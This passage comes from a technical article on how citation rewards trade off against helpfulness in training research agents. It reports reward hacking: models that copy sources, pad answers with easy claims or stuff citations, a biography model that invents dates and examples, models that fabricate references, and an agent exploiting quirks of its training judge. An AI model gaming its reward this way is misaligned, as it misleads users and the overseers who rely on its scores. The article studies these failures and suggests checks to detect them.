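Citation accuracy was lower with the crop score alone than with no citation reward. The model made its crops too large because a larger crop is more likely to contain the whole correct region. Increasing the weight on that score could therefore make citations worse.

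The benefits were less consistent for a smaller version with 3 billion parameters. On FinRAGBench-V, a set of questions about financial documents, the trained model answered 13.3% correctly, compared with 15.2% for the same model using ordinary retrieval without this training, but its citation accuracy rose from 0.3% to 27.0%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on both measures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity to turn better citation into better answers.

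### Long reports with and without the reward

Removing a citation reward had much less effect on the report-writing agent that Shao and colleagues trained. After 650 steps, they split training into two runs with the same settings, except that only one kept the citation reward, and compared the agents at step 1,300.

| Citation reward after step 650 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | AstaBench | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
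|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Off | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The 0.6-point difference is probably noise, and most of it comes from HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Two evaluations of the finished agent with the same browsing tool gave 52.8 and 54.0 on HealthBench, and 88.3 and 87.2 on the AstaBench literature test. The agent uses live web search, and the search results change even when it repeats a query.

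Only the AstaBench score includes citation quality, which makes up half of it, and this limits how much the citations can have worsened. If citation precision and recall had each fallen by 10 points, the overall score would have dropped by 5 unless higher content scores had made up for it. A smaller decline could easily go unnoticed.

The comparison also can't show what the citation reward did before step 650, because both runs had it until then. The reward had already stopped improving by that point, so most of its benefit may have come earlier. The agent's citation precision was 65.3% before reinforcement learning and about 90% at step 1,000 of the main run.

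Other parts of the reward also kept encouraging good sourcing. The format reward includes credit for having at least one citation, but it soon reached its maximum and stopped influencing training. The rubric may have mattered more. An AI model writes the rubric's initial criteria from retrieved documents, and about half of those criteria require a specific fact, so an agent has to search to meet them whether or not it gets credit for citing.

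The reward did seem to matter over a longer period. In the main run, Shao and colleagues turned it back on after 2,700 steps because citation quality had fallen without it. The AstaBench scores discussed earlier show that the decline was slow at first. The two-run comparison covered only 650 steps without the reward, so it would have missed most of the decline.

### Training on citation separately

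Developers can also avoid setting a weight by training for one quality at a time. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *PA-RAG*, did this with three Llama models that are now outdated. They first trained the models on examples of good cited answers and then used preference data in three stages:

1. For completeness, the preferred answer contains all the known short answers. The other answer misses some because the model that wrote it saw fewer of the useful documents.
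2. For robustness, the prompt includes up to four irrelevant or unhelpful documents. The preferred answer is complete, while the other answer isn't.
3. For citation, both versions share the same text up to a faulty citation. The preferred version has the corrected citation, and the other version keeps the faulty one.

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ASQA after each stage. Fluency is the MAUVE score.

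| Stage completed | Completeness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 80.1 |
| Examples of good answers | 38.0 | 75.7 | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Completeness | 44.0 | 77.7 | 68.3 | 83.9 |
| Robustness | 46.4 | 75.3 | 71.6 | 84.8 |
| Citation | 46.2 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 85.4 |

The citation stage raised precision by 5.2 points and barely changed completeness. Wu and colleagues tested the three models on four sets of questions, for 12 comparisons in total. Citation precision rose in all 12, by 1.0 to 5.4 points. Completeness rose in nine and fell in three, by at most 0.4 points. MAUVE rose slightly for all three models on ASQA.

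Completeness probably changed so little because the preference pairs differed only in their citations, so training on them didn't reward the model for leaving out sentences. Wu and colleagues also used a lower learning rate at this stage, a tenth of that in the previous two.

Training for completeness raised citation recall in all 12 comparisons but lowered citation precision in 10 of them. The preferred answers at this stage also had perfect citations, so the model could learn to support its sentences better. Precision may have fallen because the model also learned to use more of its documents and cited some that weren't relevant.

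The order of the stages mattered too. When robustness came straight after the worked examples, completeness on ASQA fell from 38.0 to 25.9, apparently because the model learned to ignore documents indiscriminately. Mixing the completeness and robustness data in a single stage gave 33.7, and doing completeness first and robustness second gave 46.4. Wu and colleagues always put citation last, so their results don't show whether it would do as little harm earlier.

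### Adjusting the weight while the model writes

A system can also change the weight on support without any retraining. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-RAG*, trained Llama 2 models, which are now outdated, to assess their own sentences as they write. For each retrieved passage, the model drafts a possible next sentence. It then estimates how likely it is that the passage is relevant, that it fully supports the sentence and that the sentence is useful. The system keeps the sentences with the highest scores:

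*score = probability of the text + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × support + w₃ × usefulness*

The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. As with the weighted sums for whole reports, changing a weight can change which candidate wins.

On ASQA, a higher weight on support raised citation precision but lowered MAUVE. Asai and colleagues argue that longer, more fluent text often contains more claims that the citations don't fully support. But MAUVE is sensitive to length, so the fall may partly reflect shorter answers rather than worse writing. Dropping the support score altogether hurt the system's performance on ASQA.

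This was a choice between sentences the model had already drafted, much like choosing the best of four answers by citation recall in the ALCE experiments. A higher weight can favor a sentence that is both fluent and well supported if one is available, but it can't make the model better at writing one.

### Why the results differ

The difference probably depends largely on whether finding the evidence is part of finding the answer. An agent can't reliably identify the novelist without finding the architect's home town, and a model that looks at the wrong part of a page will usually misread it. In both cases, the citation reward gives feedback on the steps that lead to a correct answer, which a reward for the final answer alone doesn't.

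The effect also depends on what the rest of the reward already encourages. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, nothing in the comparison model's reward encouraged it to check every clue. The report-writing agent had a detailed rubric and had already learned to cite well by the time Shao and colleagues removed its citation reward, so there was less left for that reward to improve.

How the score handles omissions also matters. The evidence score in *Chaining the Evidence* divides by the number of criteria in a fixed list taken from the question, so unlike citation recall, it can't rise when the agent leaves something out. The visual system has to cite one region for each answer, so it can't improve its score by saying less. The preference pairs in PA-RAG's citation stage differ only in their citations, so they don't reward leaving things out either. SELF-RAG's support score has no such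 protection, because it rates each sentence without accounting for what the answer leaves out.

These explanations fit the results, but the five experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm them. A direct test would train a report-writing agent from the start at several citation weights and measure completeness, fluency and citation quality separately at each one. None of the five did this. Until someone does, a weight of 0.3 is reasonable for the search agents that Zhang and colleagues trained, but we can infer little from it about the right weight for a long report.

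## What goes wrong when one side dominates the score?

If citation quality dominates the score, a system can do well by copying a source and adding little else. If helpfulness dominates, it can do well by making specific claims that no source supports. Researchers have seen both happen in training. It's less clear whether rewards also lead models to invent references. A large study from November 2026 found much of the pattern we'd expect if they do, but couldn't show that rewards caused it.

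### Copying a passage and citing it

Gao and colleagues tested how easily a system could cheat ALCE's citation measures. For each ASQA question, they returned the top search result as the answer and cited it. They then did the same with only the first two sentences of that result.

| Answer | Fluency (MAUVE) | Completeness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 |
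| Top passage, citing itself | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences of that passage | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 |

Copying a full passage and copying only two sentences of it both got nearly perfect citation scores, because a passage supports any text copied from it. Gao and colleagues argue that ALCE is safe from these shortcuts because it also measures fluency and completeness. The full passage scored badly on fluency, and the two sentences scored badly on completeness.

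That protection is weak. The passages came from Wikipedia, so they were presumably readable. They scored badly on MAUVE because it is sensitive to length, and they had 100 words while the human answers averaged 65. On completeness, the full passage was only 5.3 points behind ChatGPT.

A simple average of completeness and citation recall would rank both shortcuts above ChatGPT. The full passage would score 67.3, the two-sentence answer 58.8 and ChatGPT 57.0. ChatGPT would beat the full passage only if citation recall had less than 17% of the weight. Multiplying the two scores would put the two-sentence answer last but still leave the full passage first.

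The shortcut works less well on "why" and "how" questions, because one passage rarely contains a whole explanation. On ELI5, the top passage scored 3.0 for completeness and ChatGPT scored 12.0. But on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording with a human answer, the passage scored 19.1 and ChatGPT scored 20.6. A composite score that used ROUGE-L for answer quality would hardly separate them.

Gao and colleagues built these answers by hand, so their test shows only that copying would score well. But models do learn to copy in training, as Qwen3.5-9B did when Pham and colleagues rewarded it for supported sentences.

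Shao and colleagues use evolving rubrics that can penalise copying, but they don't report how often their agent copied. Writing new criteria requires an extra call to an AI model for every question at every training step. Adding these criteria doesn't seem to make the answers worse, since the agent scored up to 2 points lower when trained without them.

This defence works only while some reports don't copy. If they all copy, they get the same mark and the system discards the criterion. A penalty based on the amount of copied text would still separate heavy copying from light copying, but it can also lead a model to decline to answer, as Qwen3.5-9B did on most ASQA questions.

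### Citing too much and claiming too little

Citation recall treats all the pages cited for a sentence as one text. Adding another page rarely lowers the score and may supply missing support, so rewarding recall alone encourages a system to cite everything it found.

Developers have mostly blocked this problem in advance. Gao and colleagues allow three citations per statement, and the search-agent experiments either limited agents to 20 pages or penalized redundant citations. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much the agents would have cited without such restrictions.

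*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a very similar problem in training a model to write critiques. The model was first rewarded for recall, meaning how much of a human critique its own critiques covered. It wrote far too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark results. The paper also tried an F1 score, which penalizes excess critiques. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, so the judge was then told to check for repetition first. A reward for citation F1 might have the same weakness, because repeating a well-cited sentence can raise both precision and recall.

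Limits on citations cause problems too. A cap of three citations per sentence is too low for a sentence that draws on four sources. A penalty based on ALCE's precision measure would discourage useful citations, since human annotators disagreed with about a third of its "irrelevant" labels.

A system can also raise its score by adding claims that are easy to support. If sources support 12 of a report's 20 sentences, citation recall is 0.60. Adding ten well-cited sentences like "sleep is important for health" raises it to 22/30, or 0.73. This failure is predicted, but none of the training experiments described here isolates it.

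Pham and colleagues' final reward blocks one version of this problem by giving no credit for sentences that only repeat the question. A rubric with a fixed list of points also gives no credit for platitudes, but it gives none for good points that the rubric's writer didn't think of.

### Rewarding detail more than correctness

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports the clearest training result on the other side. The researchers trained a model to write biographies, using a three-part reward that included detail and correctness. Without a monitor to catch cheating during training, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11, but the total score still looked good.

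The model had learned to pack its text with exact dates, award years and the names of institutions, which increased the number of checkable claims. It also added lists of invented examples after "e.g.". Many of the false statements were based on something real in the person's life but had the wrong date, name or place.

Detail rose by 0.66 and correctness fell by 0.12. If the reward had included only those two scores, this change would have lowered the total only if correctness had more than 5.5 times the weight of detail.

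The experiment didn't involve citations, but a research agent has a similar incentive if its rubric rewards specific facts and its judge can't check them, because an invented date will then look like careful research.

### Do rewards teach models to invent references?

A made-up reference can also look like careful research. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether models invent references because training rewards answers that look well sourced. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure.

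Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third for works that don't exist.

Twelve versions of openly available models answered every question without a search tool. They came from three model families, each with a base version, trained only to continue text, and versions from three later stages, known as post-training. In these stages, developers train the model to imitate example answers, then on preference data, and in most of these families, finally with reinforcement learning.

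Each model answered under four prompts. The most important comparison was between a plain question and one that asked for at least two citations:

| Models | Answers with an invented citation, plain question | Answers with an invented citation, citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

A longer answer has more room for citations, so a third prompt called for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. With this prompt, post-trained models invented citations in about 45% of answers. The request for citations therefore had an effect beyond making answers longer.

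The base models rarely cited anything, even when asked, so their low rate doesn't show that they were careful. Naboulsi then added three more models. One of them, a base version of Qwen2.5, had a rate that rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. The increase among post-trained models stayed about the same.

Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven." In favour of the reward explanation, a simple judge that saw only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, preferred the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the judge was rewarding quantity. However, the judge was a model built for the study, and its preferences don't show what rewards the original developers used.

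Other results weaken the explanation. Naboulsi had predicted that invented citations would increase most for obscure works, where the model probably can't recall the real reference but an invented one looks plausible. That didn't happen in the set of 12 models. In the larger set of 15, which had a better chance of detecting the effect, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

The timing also fits poorly with the reward explanation. Compared with base models, the odds of an invented citation were already 10 times as high after the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates examples and receives no reward. They were 17 times as high after each of the two later stages. The examples could have passed on habits from models trained with rewards, but most of the increase came before these models received any reward themselves.

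A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, and a model that must supply two references without being able to look them up will tend to make some up. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the rate of invented citations changes.

The exact rates are uncertain. Naboulsi used an AI judge with web search, and in a hand-checked sample the judge caught 78% of the invented citations. The original analysis plan, which didn't recheck citations that an automatic lookup had marked as real, gave a failure rate of 57.2% instead of 73.7% for post-trained models asked for citations. An answer also failed if any of its citations was invented, so citing more would raise the rate even if each citation was no more likely to be invented. The increase was still large in both analyses.

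Search agents can avoid this problem if their software accepts only references to pages that the agent retrieved. That check is easy to run, but it doesn't show that the page supports the claim.

### Unsupported claims in commercial products

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues checked for such support in commercial products in August 2025. Besides the debate questions discussed earlier, their audit included 135 research questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. An AI judge compared each statement in an answer with every source the product listed. The table gives averages for seven of the products.

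| Product | Sources listed | Listed sources never cited | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 3.5 | 1.1% | 30.8% | 68.3% |
| Bing Chat | 4.0 | 36.2% | 23.1% | 65.8% |
| Perplexity search | 3.4 | 8.4% | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 3.4 | 0.0% | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
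| You.com deep research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

You.com's deep research agent listed 57 sources on average but never cited about 38 of them. The sources supported only a quarter of the agent's relevant statements, even though such a long list suggests thorough checking.

Other failures came from citing the wrong page. GPT-4.5's listed sources supported 53% of its relevant statements, but only 40% of its citations pointed to a page that supported the statement. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that the search engines often cited an irrelevant page when a supporting one was available. A system could correct those citations without changing the text of the answer.

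GPT-5's deep research reports were by far the longest, averaging 142 statements, but had the smallest share of unsupported statements, so length alone doesn't explain the poor results.

In the deep research results, 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, but 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a statement with an accurate citation has support. Both can be right only if almost all the accurate citations belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. That seems unlikely, so the 97.5% figure should be read with caution. The judge's decisions about support also correlated only moderately with human annotators' (0.62).

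The audit can't show that a reward for helpfulness caused any of these failures, because it tested finished products and didn't examine how their developers trained them. The products have also changed since then.

### When users ask for changes

A well-cited report can lose citation quality when a user asks for an edit. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had research agents write reports and then revise them. A language model played the user and asked for either a missing point or a format change, such as a short summary at the top. In a third test, the agents were told only to reflect on their reports and revise them.

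The table shows the share of cited claims that their sources supported, averaged over three sets of questions. The last three columns give the change in percentage points after one revision.

| Agent | First report | Missing point requested | Format change requested | Reflection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 69.1% | −14.5 | −14.4 | −6.6 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 74.5% | −19.5 | −33.8 | −61.3 |
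| LangChain Open Deep Research | 76.4% | −6.9 | −3.6 | −5.5 |
| DR Tulu | 69.0% | −4.8 | −2.3 | −4.1 |

The agents added the missing point more than 90% of the time, so a user who checked only for that point would usually be satisfied. But the citations got worse, even after formatting changes that should not have affected the content.

The causes varied by agent. After reflecting on its work, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. OpenAI's agent still cited sources, but its revised reports had fewer citations and fewer supported claims. LangChain's agent added claims when it reflected, but the number of supported claims didn't grow as fast.

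DR Tulu, an agent that Shao and colleagues trained partly on citation quality, lost the least. Rewarding citations may make the habit of citing more robust, but the agents differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Along with these losses, most agents' reports became less complete overall. When asked for one missing point, the agents dropped or weakened 24% to 39% of the rubric criteria that their first reports had covered.

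Chen and colleagues then tried two repairs on a smaller set of 75 questions. One turned the user's request into a step-by-step editing plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate model. With OpenAI's agent, both repairs made the revised report more complete than the first one, but neither fixed its citations. The supported share fell by 22.2 points without a repair, 26.3 with the plan and 30.4 with the separate model. But with DR Tulu, the plan turned a drop of 4.1 points into a gain of 1.3.

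### How a judge's mistakes grow with the weight

Each score in a composite contains errors, and its weight multiplies them. The following example compares two reports using the weights that Zhu and colleagues used for DeepRubric, 0.5 for the rubric and 0.2 for citation. For simplicity, the citation score is the share of claims with support, and the reports tie on everything else.

Report A is better on both measures. It scores 0.70 on the rubric, compared with 0.60 for Report B, and sources support 8 of its 10 claims, compared with 7 of 10 for B. But the citation checker wrongly accepts B's three unsupported claims and gives B a perfect 1.00.

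| Weights | Report A | Report B, correct citation score | Report B, checker's citation score | Winner in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric 0.5, citation 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 | A |
| Rubric 0.4, citation 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.54 | B |

Report A's true lead is 0.07 with either set of weights. With a citation weight of 0.2, the checker's 0.3 error shifts the gap by 0.06, which isn't enough to change the winner. With a weight of 0.3, it shifts the gap by 0.09, so training would reinforce the worse report. Rubric errors also grow with the rubric's weight. If that weight is 0.5, an AI judge that overrates a report's content by 0.2 adds 0.10 to the report's total.

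A scorer's random mistakes partly cancel out over many reports, but consistent ones are more dangerous because training reinforces whatever scores well. ALCE's checker missed about 18% of the statements that people judged to lack full support, so a model that learned to write the kind of statement it missed could raise its score without better sources.

Even light selection exposes these mistakes. In the best-of-four experiment on ASQA, the checker's score rose almost twice as much as the score from human annotators. Training selects among many more answers, so the gap could grow much larger.

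Judges that search the web can also change over time. Partway through Naboulsi's study, the judge began checking less, and the share of citations it labeled as invented rose from 37% to 49%, though the mix of citations had hardly changed. The judge later returned to its earlier level of checking, but the share stayed at 50%. If a judge shifted like this during training, the reward for the same report could change from week to week.

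### Signs that one side dominates

A developer can catch many of these problems by running each new version of a system on the same questions and tracking several measures together, because any single measure can mislead. For example, the share of supported claims rises when a system finds better sources, but also when it deletes difficult claims.

| What is happening | Text overlap with sources | Number of claims | Supported share | Answer length |
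|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Rises sharply | Often falls | Rises | Often falls |
| Dropping difficult claims | Little change | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Padding with easy claims | Little change | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Adding unsupported detail | Falls | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Better use of sources | Little change | Steady or rises | Rises | Little change |

The first three rows are signs that citation dominates the score, and the fourth is a sign that helpfulness does. These are rules of thumb based on the failures above, and nobody seems to have tested them as a set.

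The number of supported claims helps to tell the cases apart. Suppose an answer made 20 claims, 12 of them supported. If the new version makes 6 claims, all supported, the supported share rises from 60% to 100%, but the reader gets half as many supported claims. If it makes 40 claims, 15 of them supported, the reader gets three more supported claims and 17 more unsupported ones.

Padding an answer with easy claims is the hardest case to detect, because it also raises the number of supported claims. It shows up as rubric coverage that stays flat while the answer gets longer.

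Citation stuffing may not show up in the table. To detect it, a developer has to count the citations per claim and check what share of those citations help. If the count rises while the share falls, the system is probably citing extra pages just to be safe. Tracking the share of answers with no citations and the share of refusals also helps, since an average can hide both. The share of answers with no citations would have made Perplexity's uncited revisions obvious.

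During training, the developer can also check which score decides the winner. For each group of answers to the same question, the developer compares the ranking by total score with the ranking by each separate score. If the total ranking nearly always matches the citation ranking, the citation score is deciding the winner, whatever its stated weight.

These checks need a separate judge that wasn't used in training, plus a small sample checked by hand. Shao and colleagues found that the training runs with the highest rewards didn't always do best on outside benchmarks, and they suspect that their agent may have learned quirks of the training judge's scoring. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the separate judge's stay flat, the developer should fix the training judge before adjusting the weights.
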